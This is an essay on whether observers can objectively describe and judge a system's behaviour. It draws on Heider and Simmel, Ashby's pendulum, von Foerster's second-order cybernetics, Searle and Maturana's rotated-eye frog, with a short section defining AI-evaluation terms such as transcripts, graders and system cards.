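# Whether an outside observer can objectively describe and evaluate a system's behaviour

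## What it means to describe and judge a system from outside

Scientists, inspectors and judges describe and evaluate systems from outside. They usually call a description objective when it doesn't depend on who gave it. From the late 1960s, some practitioners of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued that no description can meet that standard, because somebody always has to choose what to look at and which words to use. If they were right, it is unclear how much remains of the objectivity people expect from a laboratory measurement or a safety test. This matters for AI testing because people act on testers' published accounts of what a model did and their judgements of how safe that was.

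### One film, two descriptions

Two honest descriptions of the same events can differ greatly. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. One student wrote that a solid triangle enters a rectangle, a smaller triangle and a circle appear, and the circle goes in and comes out again. Another wrote that a man had arranged to meet a girl, that she turned up with a second man, and that the two men fought. The first student was the only one of the 34 who didn't describe the shapes as living beings, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

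The other 33 all described the two triangles fighting, the large one shut in the house and trying to get out, and the large one chasing the other two. Heider and Simmel then told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. They disagreed about what caused the fight. Eighteen saw two men fighting over a woman, eleven blamed the large triangle's character, and one saw an angry mother punishing two children who had come home late.

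Thirty-five of the 36 students agreed about the temper of the large triangle, which was a piece of cardboard. The questionnaire encouraged this by asking what kind of person the triangle was and why the triangles fought. The answers are good evidence of how these students saw moving shapes, but no evidence that the triangle had a temper. The film also limited what the students saw. When a third group watched it backwards, all but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more (one featured a prisoner and an executioner), so something in the order of the movements had made the earlier stories more consistent.

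An *observer* is anyone or anything that distinguishes a system from its surroundings and describes it, such as a student with a pencil, an instrument, an institution or an AI model. The *system* is the part of the world that the observer has singled out by drawing a boundary and listing variables. *Behaviour* means the changes in the system that an observer records and relates to the system's surroundings. A *description* states what the system does. An *evaluation* judges how well it behaves, so it also needs a standard. "The large triangle hit the small one again and again" is a description, although no longer a geometrical one. "The large triangle is a bully" is an evaluation, because it depends on the speaker's idea of decent conduct.

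This use of "behaviour" goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). They started from an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings for study". They defined its output as any change it produced in those surroundings, its input as any outside event that modified it, and its behaviour as any change of the object with respect to the surroundings. They deliberately left out its internal structure. An observer has to do the abstracting, and the essay is fairly open about the choices involved. They conceded that each division in their classification of behaviour arbitrarily picks out one feature that somebody finds interesting. They defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", without saying who does the interpreting. Yet within two pages of this they also held that the purpose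 of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and that a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself, so the paper already contains both sides of the later dispute.

### The pendulum and the list of variables

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) showed how much an observer's description of a system depends on the list of variables. In his example, an observer draws a 40 cm pendulum 30° to one side, releases it and records its angle every quarter-second. The readings are 30°, 10° and −24°, with negative angles on the other side. They suggest that a pendulum at 10° moves to −24° in the next quarter-second. To check this, the observer releases the pendulum from 10°, but a quarter-second later it is at +3°. Ashby says "the system is contradicting itself" because the same state has led to two different results.

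The textbook equation for small swings shows what went wrong. If the pendulum starts an interval at angle θ₀ with angular velocity v₀, then after time t its angle is

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(ωt) + (v₀/ω) sin(ωt), with ω = √(g/L),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L the pendulum's length. For 40 cm, ω is about 4.95 radians per second, and over a quarter-second the cosine term keeps roughly a third of the starting angle. From rest at 30° the pendulum therefore reaches 10°, and from rest at 10° it reaches 3°. On the first run, however, it passed through 10° at about 140° per second, and the velocity term carried it on to −24°. Angle alone cannot predict the next reading. Angle and angular velocity together can. Ashby also mentions the pair of angle and mass, which fails, as one would expect from an equation in which mass does not appear.

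Ashby defines a system as a list of variables. A real pendulum has endless properties, including a temperature, an electrical conductivity, a crystalline structure, some radioactivity and a population of bacteria, so pointing at it and calling it "the system" doesn't specify which variables are meant. He says the experimenter's most common task is to vary the list until the same state is always followed by the same result.

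The experimenter chooses the list of variables, but whether that list gives repeatable predictions depends on how the pendulum behaves. Ashby wrote that "only certain sets of facts" will give them, a point that people who quote this passage for the observer's freedom tend to leave out. Finding such a set can be a major discovery. Rats on experimental diets gave inconsistent results until the biochemist Frederick Gowland Hopkins identified vitamins, the variable that everyone had left out. Sometimes the observer needs a different kind of variable. Nobody can predict the colour of the next throw at roulette, but the probability of red stays near a half, so replacing the colour with its probability can make the list predictable.

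Two observers can record different variables, such as angles and temperatures, and both be right. If they both want to predict a pendulum's swing and disagree about which variables they need, they can run the experiment, but it won't show whether the swing was worth predicting. Evaluating the pendulum also requires a purpose, which observers can't get from measuring it. A 40 cm pendulum takes about 0.6 seconds to swing from one side to the other. That makes it useless for a grandfather clock, which needs a one-second swing and hence a pendulum about a metre long, but perfectly good for a classroom demonstration.

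The word "system" is itself ambiguous. Principia Cybernetica Web's *System* entry quotes a later definition of Ashby's, "a set of variables selected by an observer". It also cites the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby, who cautions that people use "system" both for an observed object and for one observer's perception of it. He warns that anyone who assumes the two are identical will have difficulty talking to an observer who perceives the object differently.

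### How cybernetics came to include the observer

Cybernetics took shape at a series of meetings that the Macy Foundation sponsored between 1946 and 1953. According to the records of the American Society for Cybernetics, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired the first in New York on 8 and 9 March 1946. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann attended, as did the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. Their common subject was the causal loop, in which an effect acts back on its cause, as when a person reaching for a glass keeps correcting the path of their hand.

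In *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that gave the field its name, Wiener argued that the great successes of precise science all came in fields where the phenomenon is well isolated from the person studying it. Astronomers are too small to move the stars, and physicists are so much larger than particles that they mostly study averages over enormous numbers of them. Social scientists have neither advantage. An anthropologist changes the village by living in it, and an investigation of the stock market "is likely to upset the stock market". Social scientists also have only short runs of data, on people who live about as long as they do. Wiener concluded that such research could never be good to more than a few decimal places. He treated the observer as a disturbance to be kept small where possible, and expected less of the research where it was not.

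Mead made a different kind of proposal. In the closing remarks of a talk to the newly founded American Society for Cybernetics, she urged members to look at their own society "systematically as a system" and to work out "what in thunder we are founding" (American Society for Cybernetics, 2010). She and others at the early conferences had hoped for a language abstract enough to be shared across disciplines, but she was disappointed: "Instead, the whole thing fragmented" (American Society for Cybernetics, *A quote from Margaret Mead's 1967 'Cybernetics of Cybernetics'*). The society dates the talk to 1967, while Glanville's *Second Order Cybernetics* dates it to 1968, the year it appeared in print. Mead asked practical questions about running the organisation, such as how many members it wanted and whether it should plan to close in ten years. These questions received little attention, and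 the talk's title, which Heinz von Foerster had supplied, stayed in use longer than they did.

Von Foerster directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, where many of the people discussed here worked or visited. In 1974 he drew the distinction that gave second-order cybernetics its name, and he repeated it in a lecture that borrowed Mead's title. According to *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1979), first-order cybernetics studies the systems that people observe, while the second-order kind is "the cybernetics of observing systems" and so includes the observer in the account. The lecture also presents a formulation by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, in which the observer states the system's purpose in a first-order analysis and his own purpose in a second-order analysis. An engineer gives a first-order analysis when she says that a torpedo is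 for hitting ships, and a second-order analysis when she adds that the navy pays her to make it hit more of them. In the same lecture, von Foerster called the claim to objectivity nonsense.

The abstract of *Second-Order Cybernetics as a Fundamental Revolution in Science* describes a revolution in the method of science generally, though it notes that the term "second-order cybernetics" is still not widely known outside cybernetics and systems science. Glanville, who contributed to the movement, compared the step from first-order to second-order cybernetics to the one from Newton to Einstein. First-order cybernetics would then be a special case, good enough when the link back from the observed to the observer is weak or can be ignored. Wiener made a similar point about stars and atoms.

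The comparison is useful, but it may not support Glanville's further claim that every observation is autobiographical. In Einstein's physics, the observer's frame of reference and state of motion matter, but very little else about the observer does. Physicists moving at different speeds measure different lengths and durations, but they can calculate each other's values from their own, and they agree exactly on some quantities. Including the observer made physics more explicit without leaving more room for opinion.

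Second-order cybernetics has a philosophical counterpart in *radical constructivism*, which Ernst von Glasersfeld developed from the work of the child psychologist Jean Piaget. Scott (2004), in *Second-order Cybernetics*, quotes von Glasersfeld's description of knowledge as "an adaptive function": thinking helps us cope with the world of experience, rather than giving us a picture of the world as it might exist apart from us. On this view, people build their own knowledge and test it by its viability, meaning whether it keeps working in experience. They cannot compare it with reality itself, because they can only compare it with more experience. A constructivist can hold this view of what anyone can know without denying that something exists outside experience. Scott, a former colleague of Pask's, suggested that science rests on a hypothesis that can be worded in two ways. A realist says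 that a reality exists independently of the observer, while a constructivist proposes that we build a shared domain and treat it as independent of the observer. An experimenter could accept either wording and get the same readings from Ashby's pendulum.

### Four meanings of "objective"

A good part of the dispute comes from the word *objective*, which people use in at least four ways.

The most demanding sense of "outside" is the one the philosopher Thomas Nagel examined in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel argued that a person becomes more objective by stepping back from his own standpoint and forming a wider picture that includes it. If he could repeat this without limit, he would see the world from no viewpoint at all. Nagel valued the effort but thought the finished picture would leave things out, such as what an experience is like for the creature that has it. A simpler difficulty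 is that nobody can record everything about a pendulum, and a view from nowhere gives no reason to record its angle rather than the bacteria on it.

People also call a statement objective when it is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks about it. A statement can meet this much weaker standard even if its vocabulary depends on an observer. Ashby chose to record the angle, but he did not choose its value on the second run, which would have been 3° even if he had been certain of −24°.

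In laboratories and examination halls, a procedure is usually called objective when its result does not depend on who carries it out, as with marking multiple-choice tests or reading a protractor. People can check for this by having several observers do the job separately. This kind of objectivity is useful, but it does not guarantee truth. If someone has fixed the protractor on crooked, every careful reader will report the same wrong angle. Heider and Simmel's questionnaire came close to being objective in this sense, since 35 of 36 answers agreed about the large triangle's character, even though the triangle had no character.

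Finally, a statement can be relative to a stated frame and still be the same for everyone who adopts that frame. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 150 km/h relative to the track. Neither speed is a matter of taste, and the two do not conflict when each is stated with its frame. "Too short for a grandfather clock" is likewise a judgment relative to a frame. Such statements become misleading when someone omits the frame and says only "too short". They also do not determine which frame to use, so two people who agree about everything within each frame may still disagree about which one to choose.

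Objectivity in one of these senses does not require objectivity in the others, so an argument against one does not automatically apply to the rest. For example, showing that a view from nowhere is impossible does not show that nobody can read a protractor correctly.

The philosopher John Searle drew a related distinction, most fully in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), between *intrinsic* and *observer-relative* features of the world. Intrinsic features, such as a coin's mass and chemical composition, exist whether or not anyone is around. Observer-relative features exist only in relation to somebody's choices, uses or interests. The same object is a coin, a screwdriver or a paperweight only because people treat it as one, and even a complete chemical analysis of a coin would not reveal its value.

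Searle's main point is that claims about observer-relative things need not be mere opinion. He separated the way a thing exists from the way a claim about it can be settled. Money exists only because people accept it as money, yet "this is a ten-dollar bill" can be plainly true, and a person who sincerely believes the bill is a hundred is wrong. The attitudes that sustain money belong to a whole population, so no single holder of a banknote can change them. A claim can also be hard to settle even when it concerns things that exist independently of observers. Rembrandt and Rubens existed regardless of what anyone thought of them, but "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is hard to settle in any comparable way.

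Constructivists were largely unimpressed by Searle's confidence in the intrinsic side. Glanville recounts that Searle cared deeply that the trees and rocks should outlast him, and that von Foerster was puzzled that this could matter to Searle once he was no longer there to observe them. This is a weak reply because whether the rocks will outlast Searle, which geologists can answer with reasonable confidence, is a separate question from whether he should care.

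### The vocabulary of AI evaluation

Most of the AI models in question are language models, which produce text piece by piece. An *agent* is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or use websites. The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it responds, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any accompanying documents. The *transcript* is the record of the run, including the prompt, the text the model produced, the commands it issued and what the tools returned.

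Many current models also produce written reasoning, often called "chain of thought", before they answer or act. This reasoning is part of the output and belongs in the transcript with the rest, though readers easily mistake it for a direct view of the model's internal workings. It often helps to explain what a model does next, but it can leave out how the model reached its answer, and some developers show outsiders only a summary.

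A *score* is a number or label that sums up one or more transcripts. The *grader* is the person or model that assigns it, usually by following written instructions about what counts as, for example, a refusal or a deception. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different transcripts. Evaluators therefore repeat a test and report how often a behaviour occurred. Ashby recommended the same approach to roulette, studying the probability of a result instead of a single throw.

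Observers also have to decide what counts as part of the system. It may be the model alone, the model with its tools, or the whole product, including the developer's filters and monitors. A result for one of these may not hold for another. Developers usually publish such results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model and reports its abilities, risks and conduct in tests. Outside groups contribute some of the tests, but the developer chooses most of them, runs them and writes the account. Readers typically see scores and selected excerpts, and seldom the full transcripts.

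## A painting called obscene: von Foerster's argument against objectivity

Von Foerster argued against objectivity in a few lines of a joke-filled evening talk to a conference. He began with a proposition from the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana, who had a biological theory of the observer, and named it Maturana's Theorem Number One: "Anything said is said by an observer." He then added a corollary under his own name: "Anything said is said to an observer." Together they require a speaker, a listener and a shared language, which von Foerster took to be the nucleus of a society. He knew that the theorem looks empty, and reminded his audience that another speaker, West Churchman, had remarked that one can say a surprising amount with a tautology.

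The argument itself runs roughly as follows:

1. Objectivity demands that "the properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations".
2. Every description comes from an observer.
3. An observer can describe something only by having properties that make describing possible.
4. The demand therefore asks for a description that nobody could give, and is nonsense.
5. The negation of nonsense is also nonsense, so it is no use declaring everything "subjective" instead.

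Von Foerster proposed to drop both words and ask instead what the properties of an observer are. He compared our ignorance of these properties to the blind spot in the eye. People don't see a dark patch where the optic nerve leaves the retina, so they don't notice that they can't see there. The comparison is more hopeful than he made it sound, because the French physicist Edme Mariotte found the blind spot in the 1660s by experimenting with his own eyes.

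Step 3 establishes only that observers need certain properties to describe anything. It doesn't establish that all of these properties "enter" the description, in the sense of affecting what it says. A photograph, for example, needs both a lens and a photographer with a finger. The focal length of the lens affects the picture, but the finger doesn't unless it is in front of the lens. Few scientists would accept step 1 as a definition of objectivity anyway. They routinely report which instrument they used and how they set it up, deliberately including some of the observer's properties in the description.

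Step 5 is weaker still. If the demand in step 1 makes no sense because the observer's properties must always enter, then the statement that they do enter makes sense, and the argument depends on it. More charitably, von Foerster may have meant that "objective" and "subjective" both wrongly assume that people can separate what the object contributes to a description from what the observer contributes. This reading fits his remark that the nonsense is invisible to anyone who stays inside the usual framework. If he meant this, his claim is substantial and can be tested on a simple measurement.

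### Two thermometers

Two people measure the temperature of the same room. One reads 20 and the other reads 68. The first has a Celsius thermometer and the second a Fahrenheit one, and each number depends on somebody's decision about where to put zero and how large to make a degree. The observer's properties have certainly entered the description. But the two readings are related by

F = 1.8 × C + 32,

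and 1.8 × 20 + 32 is 68. Once the two people know this, they have nothing left to disagree about.

The formula also lets them work out which of their claims depend on the scale. Suppose the room was at 10 °C (50 °F) yesterday. The Celsius user might say that it is twice as warm today, but the Fahrenheit reading has risen by only 36 per cent, so "twice as warm" depends on using Celsius. "Warmer than yesterday" is true on both scales, and so are comparisons of changes. If the room reaches 25 °C (77 °F) tomorrow, today's rise will be twice as large as tomorrow's in both Celsius (10 degrees against 5) and Fahrenheit (18 against 9).

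This conversion is more than a convention, because further readings can test it. Any two pairs of readings will fit some straight line, but a third pair may not. Alcohol and mercury thermometers that agree at two temperatures can disagree slightly in between, because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly. Their makers then have to correct for the liquid, which is another property of the observer if an instrument counts as an observer.

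Let a description be D = f(s, o), where s is the state of the system and o is the observer's properties. Von Foerster is right that f gives no result without o. It doesn't follow that different observers get different results, since two people who read the same Celsius thermometer will normally both get 20. It also doesn't follow that, when results differ, no rule converts one observer's result into the other's. He would need at least one of these further claims to show that a description varies with the observer in a way that nobody can undo.

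### Mr X's verdict

Von Foerster argued that obscenity is not in the object. In his example, when Mr. X condemns a painting as obscene, we learn "a lot about Mr. X but very little about the painting". He said that the Supreme Court's judges tried every so often to draw up a definitive list of the properties that make an object obscene. He thought we would learn a lot from a finished list about the people who wrote it, but that their laws would be "dangerous nonsense".

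How much we learn about Mr X or the painting from his verdict depends on what we already know. If we know that he condemns every nude and nothing else, we can infer from his verdict that a painting we have never seen contains a nude. If we know neither him nor the painting, we learn little about either. Similarly, we learn little from a thermometer reading of 68 if we don't know the scale. Von Foerster's audience could learn about Mr X only because they imagined having the painting in front of them.

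Now suppose that Ms Y looks at the same painting and says it is not obscene. A conversion like the one for temperature would be a rule that takes Mr X's verdict on any painting and gives Ms Y's. If he is just stricter than she is, something close to a rule exists. He agrees whenever she calls a painting obscene, and if both gave marks from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no, a table might relate his marks to hers. But perhaps he objects to nudity and she objects to cruelty. Then his marks don't help predict hers, and anyone who wants to predict her verdict has to look at the painting.

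Someone who knew both Mr X and Ms Y well might predict every verdict correctly, but the two would still disagree. The two thermometer users stop disagreeing once they have the conversion formula. Mr X and Ms Y may agree about everything visible on the canvas, and even about each other's reasons, and still disagree about whether the town museum should hang the painting. Calling it "obscene" condemns it as well as describing it, and no conversion formula can tell them whether to condemn it.

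The courts had made more progress on this problem than von Foerster allowed. Six years before his lecture, in *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court adopted a test that depends partly on how an average person applying community standards would see the work. The definition of obscenity therefore includes an observer, and a juror can be wrong about whether the work offends local standards, however strongly he feels about it. The test can't establish that local standards are the right ones to apply, and critics of *Miller* often object on that point.

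Some evaluations can be converted as easily as descriptions. If two teachers use the same marking scheme, one's 14 out of 20 converts to the other's 70 per cent as easily as temperatures convert between scales. Mr X's and Ms Y's judgements don't convert because the two don't share a standard. Descriptions can also introduce standards. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) describes ordering a beer in a Paris café as neutrally as he can, then points out that his vocabulary has already introduced ways of assessing the scene. Calling a man a waiter, for example, allows him to be judged a good or bad one. Searle treats the contrast between objective and subjective judgements as a matter of degree, with "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" near the objective end. "Obscene" belongs well towards the subjective end, but von Foerster chose it to illustrate a claim about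 all descriptions.

### Critics and defenders

A related mistake is known in philosophy as the "worst argument in the world". The name comes from a competition that the Australian philosopher David Stove ran in 1985, giving equal weight to how bad an argument was and how many philosophers had endorsed it. He awarded himself the prize for the argument that we can know things only as they are related to us, or under our own forms of perception, and so cannot know them as they are in themselves. Franklin (2002), in *Stove’s Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, finds versions of it in several fields and quotes Alan Olding's caricature, "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see." Stove's own parody was that we can eat oysters only under the conditions that make eating possible, and therefore cannot eat them as they are in themselves.

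Franklin's positive point is more useful here. A calculator's wiring explains why it displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but engineers designed the wiring to follow arithmetic, so a full explanation has to mention arithmetic too. Similarly, an observer's properties may be what makes the observer reliable. Franklin does not discuss von Foerster, and the 1979 argument is not quite Stove's prizewinner, since it concludes that a certain demand makes no sense, not that nobody can know what a painting is like. It becomes the prizewinner when people infer from it that every description is about the describer. Franklin concedes that it is fair to ask how perception, which depends on what happens inside the head, puts us in touch with anything outside. He objects to people who go straight from that question to the answer that perception can't.

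Graham Berrisford, who writes on systems theory, does criticise von Foerster by name in *Von Foerster's ideas* (2017), an essay on his own website. He argues that the famous sayings are true but misleading, because readers take them to mean that all views are equally valid. He points out that people can apply Newton's laws without knowing anything about Newton, and read the scoreboard at a tennis match without knowing anything about the umpire. The tennis example works only while the umpire is honest. Spectators who heard that a player had bribed the umpire would want to know more about him, which is a practical form of von Foerster's question about the properties of the observer.

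Constructivists tend to answer that their critics attack a position they don't hold. Quale's 2007 commentary *Arguments that Miss the Mark*, a reply to the critic Gernot Saalmann, objects that people attack radical constructivism "for what it is not, and not for what it is". The declaration of the American Society for Cybernetics, which von Glasersfeld wrote, credits him, von Foerster and McCulloch with a theory of knowledge that avoids both realism and solipsism (the idea that only one's own mind exists). His authorship makes the declaration less persuasive as an endorsement.

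Von Glasersfeld offered a fuller defence elsewhere. In *The Radical Constructivist View of Science*, von Glasersfeld (2001) argued that science cannot get beyond the domain of experience, and he preferred the word "intersubjective" for what observers agree on. His essay *Knowing in Self-Regulating Organisms (A Constructivist Approach)* even allows a constructivist kind of objectivity, which arises when other people corroborate what an observer has found, though those people are also part of the observer's constructed experience. He could therefore accept that the formula for the two thermometers works and that each user confirms the other's readings, and still point out that neither has compared a reading with the room as it is apart from all experience.

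He has trouble explaining the third pair of readings, the one that may not fit. Wallin, in *Shaky Constructions* (1997), illustrated the problem with the theory's own account of how children learn. A child assumes that today's ball is the same one as yesterday's, finds that it bounces differently, and may have to revise the assumption. Wallin argued that if experience can contradict what a person has constructed, something independent of the construction must be responsible, so the theory relies on an outside world while claiming to assume nothing about one. McCarthy and Sears (2000), in *Science Education*, add that von Glasersfeld says "knowledge" where he should say "belief". People make their beliefs but have to discover whether they are true, and a belief can work well for years and still be false. These objections seem strong against the claim that the theory can do entirely without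 an independent world. They are weaker against the modest advice to ask what an observer has contributed, which a realist can also follow.

### Objectivity as an excuse

Twelve years after the lecture, in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) gave a moral reason for his hostility to objectivity, which he called "a popular device for avoiding responsibility". He argued that observers who leave themselves out of their descriptions turn themselves into copying machines, which nobody holds responsible for what they copy.

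He supported this by distinguishing two sorts of question. Some are decidable, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2. The rules of arithmetic determine the answer, so the person who works it out has no choice in the matter. Decidable questions can still take centuries to settle. Von Foerster mentioned Fermat's Last Theorem, which was unproved when he spoke and which Andrew Wiles proved a few years later. Other questions are undecidable in principle, because no rule determines the answer. He summed up the difference in a paradoxical slogan, "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." We are responsible for our answers to these questions because we are free to choose them.

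Some of his examples of undecidable questions are weaker than others. He included the origin of the universe because nobody was there to watch it and people give many different answers. By that standard, the extinction of the dinosaurs would be undecidable too. In the same passage he mentions that radio antennas can pick up remnants of the Big Bang, and that sort of evidence makes one answer better than another.

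Von Foerster also gave the example of a murderer. He said that nobody can know whether the man is or was insane, and that we have only what various people say about his sanity, for which each of them is responsible. This example is closer to the obscene painting. Many courts ask whether the accused knew what he was doing or knew that it was wrong. Evidence bears on that question, such as whether he hid the knife or telephoned the police and asked them to arrest the devil. But evidence about the murderer cannot show that this is the right test of insanity. An expert who tells the court that the man is sane according to "the science", without mentioning the test, is hiding a choice in the way von Foerster complained of.

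But people are also responsible for their answers to decidable questions. An inspector who misreads a pressure gauge and passes a dangerous boiler is to blame because there was a correct reading and he got it wrong. If the reading had been up to him, it would be hard to say what he had done wrong. We can blame someone for a false report only if the report is false whatever he thinks, so responsibility depends on some of the objectivity that von Foerster wanted to abolish.

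In the 1979 lecture, von Foerster introduced responsibility through Pask's two stipulations, by which an observer sets a purpose either for the system or for himself. He thought that anyone studying society had to set their own purpose, because otherwise somebody else would set it for them and they would have the excuse "I just obey orders". A museum curator who says that a painting is there to teach visitors about Dutch history has given the painting a purpose. If she adds that she also wants to please the donor, she has stated her own purpose, and visitors have a reason to be wary of her praise, though they can still measure the canvas for themselves.

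## A frog with a rotated eye: Maturana on behaviour and the observer

Von Foerster took his proposition about observers from Maturana, who had reached it through biology. Maturana studied frog vision early in his career and co-wrote a famous 1959 paper, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, with three others. He later came to think that an eye doesn't tell a brain anything. He explained why using another scientist's experiment on frogs.

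### Turning the eye

In the early 1940s, the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry operated on newts, frogs and toads. He cut the optic nerve, rotated the eyeball 180 degrees and waited for the nerve to grow back, which it does in amphibians but not in people. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), he wanted to know whether the animal would recover normal vision or see the world upside down and back to front for the rest of its life.

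The frog struck in the opposite direction from its prey. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, the inversion lasted indefinitely and training didn't correct it. Many biologists at the time believed that growing nerve fibres connected fairly indiscriminately and that use sorted them out afterwards, in which case the frog should have recovered. Sperry concluded that each fibre carries a chemical label that guides it to its old target in the brain.

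A frog whose eye has been turned by 180 degrees strikes at the point opposite the fly, across the centre of the eye's view. The fly's position can be measured from that centre, as x degrees forwards and y degrees up. Each patch of the retina receives light from one such position, and in a normal frog, activity in the patch triggers a strike towards that position. Turning the eye moves every patch to the opposite side of the centre but leaves its connections unchanged. A fly at (x, y) therefore excites the patch that used to receive light from (−x, −y), and the frog strikes there. If the fly is 20 degrees in front of the centre and 10 degrees below it, the tongue goes 20 degrees behind and 10 degrees above. The frog would still hit a fly at the exact centre.

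Maturana and Varela (2001), in *Древо познания*, the Russian edition of *The Tree of Knowledge*, describe an experiment in which a surgeon rotates one eye of a tadpole without damaging the optic nerve. Once the tadpole has grown into a frog, it hits a worm accurately when the rotated eye is covered, but misses by 180 degrees when the normal eye is covered. The same frog makes both strikes, so a damaged tongue or a poor appetite can't explain the miss. Maturana and Varela add that the frog makes the same mistake however often the test is repeated.

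They may have been wrong about that. Pallas (2017) writes in *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* that Sperry didn't realise frogs can eventually correct the wiring between eye and brain. After a surgeon rotates one eye, tadpoles of the clawed frog *Xenopus* can also realign the connections that combine the views of their two eyes.

### What the frog does and what the observer sees

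Sperry was studying how nerves find their targets, but Maturana and Varela concluded from his experiment that the frog's nervous system links a disturbance at one place on the retina to the contraction of certain muscles, in the same way before and after the operation. They held that up, down, front and back, as features of the outside world, belong to the experimenter's description. The error does too, because only someone who can see both the frog and the worm can tell that the tongue went the wrong way.

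The frog may well have no notion of a mistake, but it doesn't follow that the observer creates the gap between tongue and worm by noticing it. If the experimenter covered the frog's good eye and left the room, the frog would probably still miss the worm.

Maturana's reading depends on his more general idea of a *structure-determined system*, which he defines in *Reality* (1988) as one in which everything that happens at each instant depends on the system's own structure at that instant. Something outside the system can trigger a change but can't determine what the change will be, just as the same push of a finger rings a doorbell or plays a note on a piano.

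Maturana (1978) argued in *Biology of Language* that outside things cannot specify what happens in a system. He called an interaction in which they did so an "instructive interaction". If such interactions existed, any two systems would end up in the same state after the same treatment, and no scientist could tell them apart. Scientists do tell systems apart, so he concluded that there are no instructive interactions, and that talk of an organism receiving information is at best a metaphor.

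This rules out less than he thought. Write the system's next state as

s′ = F(s, p),

where s is its present structure and p is whatever disturbs it. Maturana is right that p alone doesn't determine s′, but s alone doesn't determine it either. If the frog stays the same and the fly moves, the tongue goes somewhere else. Somebody who saw only the tongue could even work out where the fly was. This works for the operated frog too, after a change of sign in both coordinates, much as a formula converts Fahrenheit into Celsius. The operation loses no information about the fly, although it makes that information useless for catching it.

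Maturana also held that the nervous system is a closed network, in which changes in the activity of some neurons lead only to changes in the activity of others. On this view, the environment is just the part of the loop through which muscles affect the senses, and "inside" and "outside" exist only for an observer. The *Xenopus* tadpoles partly support him. A nervous system can presumably align the connections of two eyes by comparing its own activity, without an observer supplying the fly's location, but the comparison helps only because both eyes see the same surroundings.

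### The pilot and the submarine

In the 1978 essay, Maturana compared an organism to a pilot who lands in thick fog using only his instruments. When his wife and friends praise the landing, he is baffled. He says he didn't fly or land, but only manipulated the plane to get a certain sequence of readings. In *The Tree of Knowledge*, the pilot becomes a man who has spent his whole life inside a submarine. People on the shore congratulate him by radio on avoiding the reefs and surfacing gracefully. He thinks they must be joking, because he knows only levers, buttons and dials, and the relations he has learnt to keep between them.

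The submarine is the better analogy, since a real pilot knows that he is flying. But in both stories, the outsiders know something that the man at the controls doesn't. Suppose someone sets the plane's altimeter 10 hectopascals too high, so that it reads nearly 300 feet too high. The pilot can keep every reading right for a good approach until he hits a hill. A surgeon who rotates a frog's eye misleads the frog in much the same way.

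Maturana came close to saying this himself. He wrote that what goes on inside the plane results in a flight only if the plane's structure matches its medium, and that the same internal events could occur without that match. Neither the pilot nor his wife, therefore, decides whether the plane is flying.

Someone who knew about altitude designed the altimeter. The frog had no designer, so Maturana explains its aim by *structural coupling*. Repeated encounters with a medium select, from the structures a system might have, one that lets it keep operating there without falling apart. One of his examples is bone. The body continually lays down thin layers of bone in no particular direction and reabsorbs them, but it tends to spare the layers under stress. The remaining bone lines up with the load, although nothing in the body contains a plan of the forces. Frogs acquired their aim over many generations,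 as the ones that caught more prey left more descendants.

Coupling can also happen within one life. Maturana and Varela describe a lamb separated from its mother for a few hours just after birth. It grows and walks normally but never learns to play with other lambs. They connect this with the licking it missed, though they admit they can't fully explain it.

Maturana and Varela's rule for describing such systems is to keep two kinds of description separate. An observer can describe how the frog's neurons act on each other, without mentioning the fly, or how the frog moves in relation to flies, without mentioning the neurons. Understanding the frog takes both. People go wrong when they switch between the two without noticing and treat the fly they can see as something inside the frog's head. "Activity here makes these muscles contract" is an internal description, and "It struck backwards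 when the fly was in front" is the observer's description. "It thought the fly was behind it" mixes the two by placing the observer's fly inside the frog.

They meant the rule to avoid two errors. One is the belief that a nervous system works with pictures of the world. The other is solipsism, which they rejected because it can't explain why organisms' behaviour suits their surroundings so well.

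The rule is good advice against describing events from the frog's point of view, but it doesn't justify banning talk of representation. The frog consistently misses by 180 degrees because neighbouring points on its retina connect to neighbouring points in its brain. Neuroscientists such as Pallas call this arrangement a topographic map. The map is a fact about neurons, and its layout follows that of the scene in front of the eye. Maturana and Varela preferred to call it a correlation, but predicting where the tongue will go requires the same geometry under either name.

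### Objectivity in parentheses

In 1988 Maturana applied this reasoning to people, who are also living systems. He thought they could follow either of two "explanatory paths". Someone on the path of *objectivity without parentheses* takes the human ability to know for granted and assumes that things exist whether or not anyone knows about them. They settle arguments by appealing to something independent, such as matter, mind or God. They believe there is only one reality, so anyone who disagrees with them must be wrong about it. Maturana wrote that on this path a claim of knowledge is "a demand for obedience".

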